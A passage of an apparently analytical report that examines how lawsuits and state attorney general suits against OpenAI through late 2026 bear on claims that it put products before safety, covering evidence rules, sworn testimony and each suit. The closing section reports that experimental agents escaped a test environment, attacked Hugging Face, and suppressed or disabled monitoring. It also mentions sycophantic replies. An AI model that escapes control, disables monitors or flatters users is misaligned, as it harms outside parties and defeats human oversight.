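| Punitive damages | Malice, oppression or fraud by the company's leaders | Supports the override claim if it concerns the launch |

The resources claim is missing from the table because no plaintiff has to prove it. Leike's most specific criticism was about Superalignment's computing power, but a jury could decide every one of these suits without learning how much the team asked for or received.

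A negligence claim comes closer to addressing whether OpenAI put products before safety. The Raines' lawyers argue that a reasonable company would have tested GPT-4o thoroughly before releasing it, so the length of the testing could matter. But a company can be negligent through oversight, which is how OpenAI explains the sycophancy problem, without having ranked products above safety.

Four of the eight suits that the coordination motion discusses also allege that OpenAI was negligent because it broke California's law against deliberately aiding a suicide. Leike did not accuse the company of anything like that, so if the plaintiffs failed to prove it, that would not be evidence against what he said.

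OpenAI could also win even if everything Leike wrote was true. It could persuade a jury that GPT-4o was not a substantial factor in a death, or persuade a judge that strict liability does not apply. According to the National Law Review, the company calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its court papers, and product liability traditionally covers products, not services. A ruling for OpenAI on that point would end the strict liability claims without anyone examining how the company tested the model.

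A partial win would be just as hard to interpret. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), the Supreme Court of California held that juries in strict liability cases can divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the injured person. If a jury set the loss at $10 million and assigned 40% of the fault to the user, the company would owe $6 million. That 40% would reflect the jurors' view of how the injury happened, not how much the company cared about safety.

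### Malice, oppression or fraud

Punitive damages come closest to Leike's charge because they depend on what the company's leaders knew and did. California's *Civil Code section 3294* allows them when the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by "clear and convincing evidence". Malice includes intent to injure and "despicable conduct" carried on "with a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". Oppression means treating people cruelly and unjustly, in a "despicable" way, while knowingly ignoring their rights. Fraud covers deliberate deceit and the concealment of an important fact. The Raines' lawyers allege malice and oppression.

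Punitive damages in these cases require clear and convincing evidence, while for most other questions jurors only have to think a claim more likely true than not. The law gives no percentage for the higher standard, but suppose jurors treat it as 80%. A juror who started at even odds and heard evidence three times as likely if OpenAI had knowingly ignored a danger as if it had not would reach 75%. That is enough for an ordinary finding but not for punitive damages, so a jury could refuse to award them even if most jurors thought OpenAI had probably ignored the danger knowingly.

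The plaintiff must also show that an officer, director or "managing agent" committed, authorised or approved the misconduct. Justia's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages*, a standard jury instruction with notes, cites a ruling that this too needs clear and convincing proof. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the Supreme Court of California decided that "managing agent" covers only employees with substantial independent authority over corporate decisions, so the power to hire and fire is not enough.

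This requirement has defeated several claims. Proskauer's *CRST, Inc. v. Superior Court, 11 Cal. App. 5th 1255 (2017)* (2017) summarizes a truck-collision case in which an appeal court removed one before trial because the fleet manager at issue had no authority to set corporate policy. Horvitz & Levy's *Court of Appeal vacates punitive damages* (2018) reports that a jury awarded $75 million in a dispute between the city of Modesto and the chemical company Dow, and that another appeal court threw out the punitive damages.

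The claim that OpenAI denied its safety team resources resembles one made in a nursing home case. The plaintiffs alleged that the company had underfunded and understaffed the home where their mother died, and that its leaders were responsible. According to Horvitz & Levy (2009), the courts struck out the claim for punitive damages at the start because the plaintiffs asserted the leaders' involvement without facts to show it. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI would likewise have to show which leader refused the resources and what that person knew about the danger to users.

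The rule gives plaintiffs' lawyers a strong reason to focus on a named executive. In the Raine complaint, the family alleges that Altman "personally" overruled his staff, but Kahn and colleagues' source said Murati refused the extension. Either executive's decision would probably satisfy section 3294, since both were officers, so the family could win on this point even if their lawyers have named the wrong person.

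Even an award of punitive damages might not confirm that OpenAI ignored known dangers to launch GPT-4o, because the lawyers also allege that OpenAI kept the model on the market after learning that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. A jury could call that malice and still think the May 2024 testing was adequate. A refusal to award punitive damages would not refute Leike either, because a company can give safety too little attention without doing anything "despicable".

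### OpenAI's posts as evidence

OpenAI's blog posts are hearsay too, but the California Code's *Evidence Code Section 1220* (2024) exempts a party's own statements from the hearsay rule when the other side offers them. A Court of Appeal passage reproduced by Alexi explains that this covers all of a party's statements, not just admissions. The statement must still be relevant, and a judge can exclude it under section 352 if it would mislead or prejudice the jury much more than it would help.

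The families could therefore show a jury OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update and its post on long conversations. OpenAI cannot use the same section to prove its own claims, because the exception applies only to statements offered against the party that made them. To convince jurors that GPT-5 gave fewer bad replies about self-harm, it will probably have to call someone who ran the tests and can answer the plaintiffs' questions.

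OpenAI's apology for flattery has limited relevance to the Raines' case because it described an update that OpenAI released after Adam's death. A judge might exclude the apology or tell the jury that it proves little. It would be more relevant to Zane Shamblin's case, since he died a few months after the update and had been using ChatGPT for months.

Leike's thread is harder to use, although the lawyers quote it in several complaints. He posted it after leaving OpenAI, so he was not speaking for the company, and his words are hearsay if a family offers them to prove that OpenAI neglected safety. The simplest solution is for Leike to testify.

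Two neighbouring rules in the California Code's *California Evidence Code Article 1. Confessions And Admissions* (2007) give the lawyers other options. Under section 1221, a statement counts against a party who has shown that they believe it. This may be why it matters that the Carrier complaint says Altman "agreed" with Leike. But Altman agreed only that OpenAI had "a lot more to do", not that safety had taken a backseat.

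Section 1222 covers statements by people a party has authorised to speak for it. The preparedness representative told the Post that the testing schedule was "squeezed". If OpenAI approved the interview, his words might count as the company's own, but someone would first have to prove who he was and what he said, and reporters rarely identify anonymous sources.

Under section 1151 of the Evidence Code, plaintiffs also cannot use repairs or precautions taken after an event to prove negligence or "culpable conduct". The rule is meant to avoid discouraging people from fixing things. In a negligence claim over Adam's death, the families' lawyers could not argue that OpenAI must have been careless because it later added sycophancy tests and parental controls.

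*Ault* created an exception for strict liability. The plaintiff blamed a crash on the vehicle's aluminium alloy gear box. Three years after the accident, the manufacturer switched to malleable iron. The jury heard about the change and awarded $700,000. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict because section 1151 is about culpable conduct, which strict liability does not require. The court also thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would risk many more lawsuits by leaving a product unimproved just to keep evidence of the improvement out of one trial.

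Justice Clark dissented, arguing that companies change products for many reasons, such as cost or looks, and that carmakers make hundreds of changes a year without admitting that the old parts were defective. His objection seems stronger for ChatGPT than for a gear box, because OpenAI updates its models constantly, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides flattering users less. A jury could easily mistake an ordinary improvement for an admission that the earlier model was defective.

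The Raines sue for both strict liability and negligence, so the same jurors might consider the new tests on the strict liability claim but have to disregard them on the negligence claim. Section 1151 does not cover the April rollback or OpenAI's May promises in the cases of people who died in the summer of 2025, because both came before those deaths. Their families can use both to show what OpenAI knew by then. GPT-5's release in August came after the deaths, so section 1151 can apply to it.

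Federal courts apply the ban more widely. *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases*, a chapter on the rules of evidence, notes that the federal version has also covered strict liability since 1997. This could matter in the Soelberg case, where the mother's estate is suing in state court and the son's in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reported that a judge had let both suits continue without deciding the disputed facts. If both reach trial, the state jury might hear about OpenAI's later safety tests as evidence that GPT-4o was defective, while the federal jury might not.

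## What courts, sworn testimony and state authorities have added

No court has yet made a finding about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. By December 2026 a San Francisco judge was managing a growing group of private suits over ChatGPT, a federal jury had heard former OpenAI leaders testify about Altman, and ten state attorneys general had sued the company. Some of the resulting evidence does not come from the 2024 press reports, but nearly all of that part concerns other models or other years.

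### The private suits in late 2026

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request to group the California cases after a hearing on 30 January 2026. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, he noted that OpenAI and Altman supported the request. Matthew Raine and First County Bank, which is suing over the killing of Suzanne Adams, opposed it. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, but the order lists 12. The thirteenth is probably Taylor Rose Knowlton's suit, which Murphy left out because he saw no sign that her lawyers had given proper notice.

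Little can be inferred from who took which side. A company facing many similar suits saves money by answering the same questions once. The Raines had sued ten weeks before the next group of plaintiffs and may not have wanted to wait for them.

Murphy froze all the cases until the courts assigned one trial judge to the whole group. In the meantime, nobody could file discovery motions or pursue a challenge to a complaint's legal adequacy, but he told lawyers already in discovery disputes to keep negotiating in good faith.

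In their request, the lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs told the court that all the cases they wanted to group involved the same product "(and even version)". That is true only if "version" means anything called GPT-4o, because OpenAI had changed the model between Adam Raine's death and the later deaths. Murphy did not decide the point in his order and found only that the cases were complex and suitable for handling together.

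At a hearing on 24 July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told the San Francisco court that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that the litigation could last for years. As far as public reports show, by early December no judge in the grouped cases had ruled on a demurrer or set a trial date, and no internal OpenAI document about the GPT-4o launch had become public through these cases.

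### Rulings in other chatbot cases

Soelberg's estate filed its own suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, in federal court on 29 December 2025. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss it or pause it in favour of the state case over the death of Soelberg's mother. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that he refused on 13 April 2026. Federal judges can defer to a similar state case only in "exceptional" circumstances, and Seeborg had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. He also wrote that OpenAI's lawyers "repeatedly misstate the law" on this point.

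Seeborg was deciding which court should hear the dispute, so he made no finding about ChatGPT, but part of his reasoning matters for the override claim. He explained that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, and that those may differ between users who harm themselves and users who harm other people. The plaintiffs therefore can't rely on proof of general knowledge in every case. If discovery turned up a 2024 email warning that GPT-4o handled suicidal users badly, it would be powerful evidence for the Raines but much weaker evidence for the estate of Suzanne Adams.

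OpenAI has also tried to end some suits on purely legal grounds. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and victims' families have sued because the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT about weapons and crowds. Field (2026) reported in Law360 that OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida in October 2026 to dismiss three suits over the shooting. It argued that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product and so cannot be a defective one. If Ikner used the default model in the days before the shooting, these cases concern the late-March update, GG, rather than the GPT-4o launched in May 2024.

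The closest thing to a precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which ended in a settlement. Two firms that represent many of the OpenAI plaintiffs, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, filed the suit in October 2024. The judge let most of the claims go ahead and rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment covered its chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government. Had that argument succeeded, OpenAI could have used it to defeat suits over what ChatGPT wrote, however little testing it had done. The case made it easier for families to sue chatbot companies, but it is not evidence about OpenAI's conduct.

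### The trial of Musk's suit

The one trial at which former OpenAI leaders have testified was about the company's structure. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competitor, sued Altman, Brockman and the company in 2024, accusing them of betraying its non-profit mission. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had sent the case to a jury. The main question was whether OpenAI had broken a promise to operate as a charitable trust.

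The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. Musk said he would appeal. The decision was about timing, so it neither vindicates Altman nor confirms the witnesses' criticism of him.

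The trial was also a poor place to learn about product testing. Gonzalez Rogers had made clear early on that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI, as Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported. But Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), so his lawyers had a reason to bring up a rushed launch if they could. Press accounts mention no testimony about the May 2024 tests, but given the judge's limit, that is only very slight evidence that there was nothing to find.

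### What former colleagues said under oath

Jurors watched a recorded deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, on 6 May. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board that examined models before release. A lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, and she said "no".

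Murati's testimony is better evidence than the anonymous interviews of 2024, and it does not depend on them. She testified under her own name, at risk of prosecution for perjury, about something Altman had told her directly. But she was describing a different model from GPT-4o. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that *The New Yorker* identified it as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced six months earlier. Her answer also does not establish that OpenAI released the model without a review, only that Altman had given her a false reason why it could.

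Her testimony can support the schedule claim about GPT-4o only indirectly, as evidence of a habit. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that Altman did or did not habitually look for ways round safety reviews. If he did, the reader puts the chance that the launch date fixed the testing of GPT-4o at 70%, and if he did not, at 40%. The reader begins with

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55%.

If Murati's testimony is four times as likely given the habit as without it, the probability of the habit rises to 80%, and the schedule claim rises to

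0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64%.

Testimony that is strong evidence about how someone behaved in 2023 will usually be much weaker evidence about a particular launch in 2024. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a likelihood ratio of 4 for the habit becomes about 1.5 for the claim.

There are also reasons to be careful with Murati's account. She now runs a rival laboratory, Thinking Machines Lab. Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that she backed Altman's return in November 2023 because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. She could distrust him and still prefer his return to a collapse. But Hayden Field, in The Verge's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, judged that her exhibits "mostly confuse her own story".

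*Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*, a Reuters story published by CNA, quoted a memo that counts in her favour. She wrote it to Altman in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed and long before these disputes, and told him that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals was producing "chaos and churn". Because she wrote it privately, with no lawsuit in view, it is good evidence that at least one senior person thought OpenAI was rushing well before the competition of 2024. But she was complaining about management, and the quoted passage does not mention safety.

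Accounts of Murati's testimony differ on whom she described as "creating chaos." According to the Lines complaint, she meant Altman, but Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she meant Musk. Particle's summary agrees with the complaint, so Bloomberg's version may be a mistake.

Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year before he and other directors removed Altman in November 2023, so his doubts began about 18 months before GPT-4o came out. The Raines' claim that he quit over that launch could still be true, since the launch may have been what finally made him leave, but the reports of the trial do not say that he blamed the model for leaving.

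| Witness | Reported testimony | Model or period | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Altman misled her about a safety review and was not always truthful | 2023, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo | Runs a competitor; supported his return |
| Ilya Sutskever | Had concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year | Late 2022 to November 2023 | Voted to remove Altman |
| Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former directors | Had concerns about his truthfulness | Up to November 2023 | Voted to remove Altman |
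| Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official | Felt that Altman had been honest with him | His own dealings with Altman | Works for OpenAI |
| Bret Taylor, chairman | Altman was open about his conflicts of interest | Late 2023 onwards | Chairs the board that oversees Altman |

Altman denied the general charge of dishonesty, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him under cross-examination whether he was honest, Altman first answered "I believe so" and then amended it to "yes". Molo asked him about criticism from eight witnesses, including Musk, and Altman said repeatedly that he had not seen his former colleagues' testimony. OpenAI's lead lawyer called Molo's approach "character assassination".

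A hesitant answer is weak evidence of dishonesty, because careful witnesses hedge more than confident liars do. It matters more that several people who had worked closely with Altman agreed under oath that he was not always candid. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever served on the same board and probably shared information, so their accounts are not three separate confirmations, but Murati had her own dealings with him.

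The testimony also affects how far to trust OpenAI's assurances. Much of what the public knows about GPT-4o's safety testing comes from the company, and a reader who distrusts its chief executive will want outside confirmation. But that distrust isn't a reason to doubt every number in a system card, which many employees help to produce.

Nobody is reported to have asked Murati whether she refused to give the GPT-4o testers more time, as Kahn and colleagues' source said.

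Saunders's September 2024 Senate testimony also concerns the period before GPT-4o. Knowingly lying to a congressional committee can be a crime, so his statements to the senators about testing and resources deserve more weight than his similar remarks on a podcast.

The trial also made internal documents public, including emails, text messages and private notes that Brockman wrote in 2017. In one note he wrote that he could not say "we are committed to the non-profit". The notes are evidence that OpenAI's leaders were thinking about money long before they had a popular product, which is relevant to the company's mission, but they are not evidence of what happened in a test seven years later.

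### Florida's complaint

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the first state suit on 1 June 2026. His office's *Complaint* (2026) accuses Altman and five OpenAI entities of breaking the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers a community.

A state attorney general can often demand documents from a company before suing. If Uthmeier's lawyers had obtained OpenAI's records, their complaint could offer new facts that the families' complaints don't. They write that the office "investigated the matters alleged", but they plead everything except the defendants' public statements "on information and belief", the same phrase the families' lawyers use.

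In the first 99 paragraphs, about a third of the document, they cite OpenAI's website and LinkedIn posts, academic studies, news stories and other people's lawsuits, and use nothing obtained by subpoena. They take their account of Adam Raine's conversations from his parents' complaint, and quote Brockman's private notes from *The Times of India* and Ars Technica.

The lawyers rely on a *New Yorker* investigation from April 2026 as evidence of Altman's character. It drew on more than 100 interviews and is newer and much broader than the 2024 reports, but some interviewees may have spoken to the Washington Post or the Wall Street Journal two years earlier. Musk's lawyers referred to the article when they questioned Altman, and Florida also cites coverage of Musk's trial, so the article, the trial and the complaint overlap.

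The most serious part concerns what Altman knew. According to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*, Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI's own documents had warned since at least 2023 that the model could coach people on committing crimes, and that Altman overruled the safety staff. If the state could prove this, it would support the override claim. But the documents may be public, since OpenAI published a safety report on GPT-4 in March 2023 that described dangerous replies from early versions. If the allegation about overruling staff rests on Murati's testimony, it goes further than she did, because she described a false assurance about a review, not an objection that Altman dismissed.

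The Florida Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings". According to ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI, claiming it's downplaying safety issues*, OpenAI called the tragedies in the lawsuit deeply serious and said it had introduced protections for users, particularly minors, including parental controls and tools for detecting a user's age. This responds to the claim that ChatGPT is unsafe for children but does not address the charge that the company suppressed internal warnings.

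The studies in the complaint are weaker evidence of harm than the lawyers suggest. MIT research on which OpenAI collaborated found that people who spent more time each day with ChatGPT over four weeks were lonelier and depended on it more. But participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may simply have used it more. The complaint also describes a chatbot that cheerfully encouraged a trip into the woods when a researcher posed as a girl who was hearing voices, but the lawyers do not say that the chatbot was ChatGPT.

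Florida could also win without proving much about testing, because consumer protection law mainly covers what a company told its customers. A judge could find that OpenAI oversold ChatGPT's safety to parents, and order it to stop, without learning whether anyone cut a test short. The state is trying to prove that OpenAI's assurances were false, whereas Leike complained about how much effort OpenAI put into safety.

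In late September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction to halt the development of new models until OpenAI adopted additional safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). He filed the request within the June case (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The request concerns future models, so even a ruling in his favour would provide little evidence about a launch in 2024. Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation into the Florida State shooting, for which prosecutors have reviewed Ikner's chat logs. That investigation could produce records that the civil complaint lacks.

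### The eight suits of 14 October

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own state court (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). The attorneys general allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and that the chatbot reinforces delusions and encourages users to hurt themselves or others. They also want courts to bar OpenAI from building models that improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which relayed a Reuters story.

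Arizona's accusation is the closest to Leike's. The state's lawyers argue that OpenAI has let commercial priorities overshadow essential safety measures, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). The article also reports that the states refer to the families' wrongful-death cases, which take their account of the launch from the 2024 press reports. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) summarises the general accusation as a "reckless pursuit of profit".

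None of these reports mentions a memo, email or test record that the states obtained from OpenAI. Reporters can miss one in eight long documents, but an internal message about a rushed launch would probably have made the headline. Unless such a record turns up, the suits are evidence that prosecutors in eight states found the public case persuasive enough to sue. Their judgement has some value, because government lawyers have reputations to protect and can choose other targets. But officials who win elections by protecting children also gain from suing an unpopular company, and these eight acted together.

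OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that "no system is perfect" and that the company would keep improving protections such as parental controls, break reminders and versions of the model suited to a user's age. The company also offered to work with the states on "realistic" AI policies. As in OpenAI's reply to Florida, he was defending the product as it stood in 2026.

### California and the Hugging Face attack

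California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the actions of its experimental agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), not over anything ChatGPT wrote. In July, the agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his complaint accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance by testing the models without adequate safeguards.

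Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in October. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to his complaint, the company told the office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate that figure to an investigator, so it is probably accurate or too low. It is also the clearest example in any of the state suits of information that came from the company in an official inquiry and not from the press.

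The figure of 80 incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or how serious each incident was. Eighty escapes in a thousand tests would be alarming, while eighty in ten million might reflect careful logging of small faults. A company that watches its agents closely will also count more incidents. Bonta publicly called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could leave the impression of 80 similar attacks, but that is not what OpenAI is said to have reported.

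Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) shows that the rest of Bonta's evidence comes largely from OpenAI's own publications. In October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta uses both to argue that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. Publishing these findings was more open than hiding them, but OpenAI may still have promised more than it could deliver.

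CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also reports an allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face. If employees saw the signs and carried on because stopping would have delayed a model, that would be close to the override claim, though for a different product. If nobody noticed, it would be a failure of monitoring, one of the areas where Leike had wanted OpenAI to spend more effort.

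Bonta blamed the attack on an internal culture that put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Leike had said nearly the same thing two and a half years earlier. Unlike Leike, Bonta did not work at OpenAI, and he must still prove his description of its culture. But this suit is closer to Leike's warning than any of the GPT-4o cases, because agents that escape a test environment and disable their monitors are the sort of problem he was warning about.

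The new evidence therefore supports the part of the warning that the families' lawsuits hardly address. But a breach in July 2026 is weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities in May 2024. The company may have changed its practices several times between those dates, and the problem may be so difficult that a well-funded safety team would have failed too. Pusateri made a version of the second argument when he said the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He added that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and set up a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions.

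If other laboratories have similar incidents, OpenAI is less likely to be unusually careless, but it and its competitors could all have put products first. Records of what the safety teams asked for before July 2026, and what they received, would be much more informative. California's investigators are better placed than the families to obtain them, because the state's suit concerns how OpenAI tests its models rather than what caused a particular death.

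The government of British Columbia has also sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at a school in the Canadian province, alleging that the company failed to report violent activity on the shooter's ChatGPT account. The case could produce evidence about warnings that people inside the company saw, because the central question is who at OpenAI knew about the account and what they decided. That evidence would concern how OpenAI handled one dangerous user, and the May 2024 tests would have no bearing on it.
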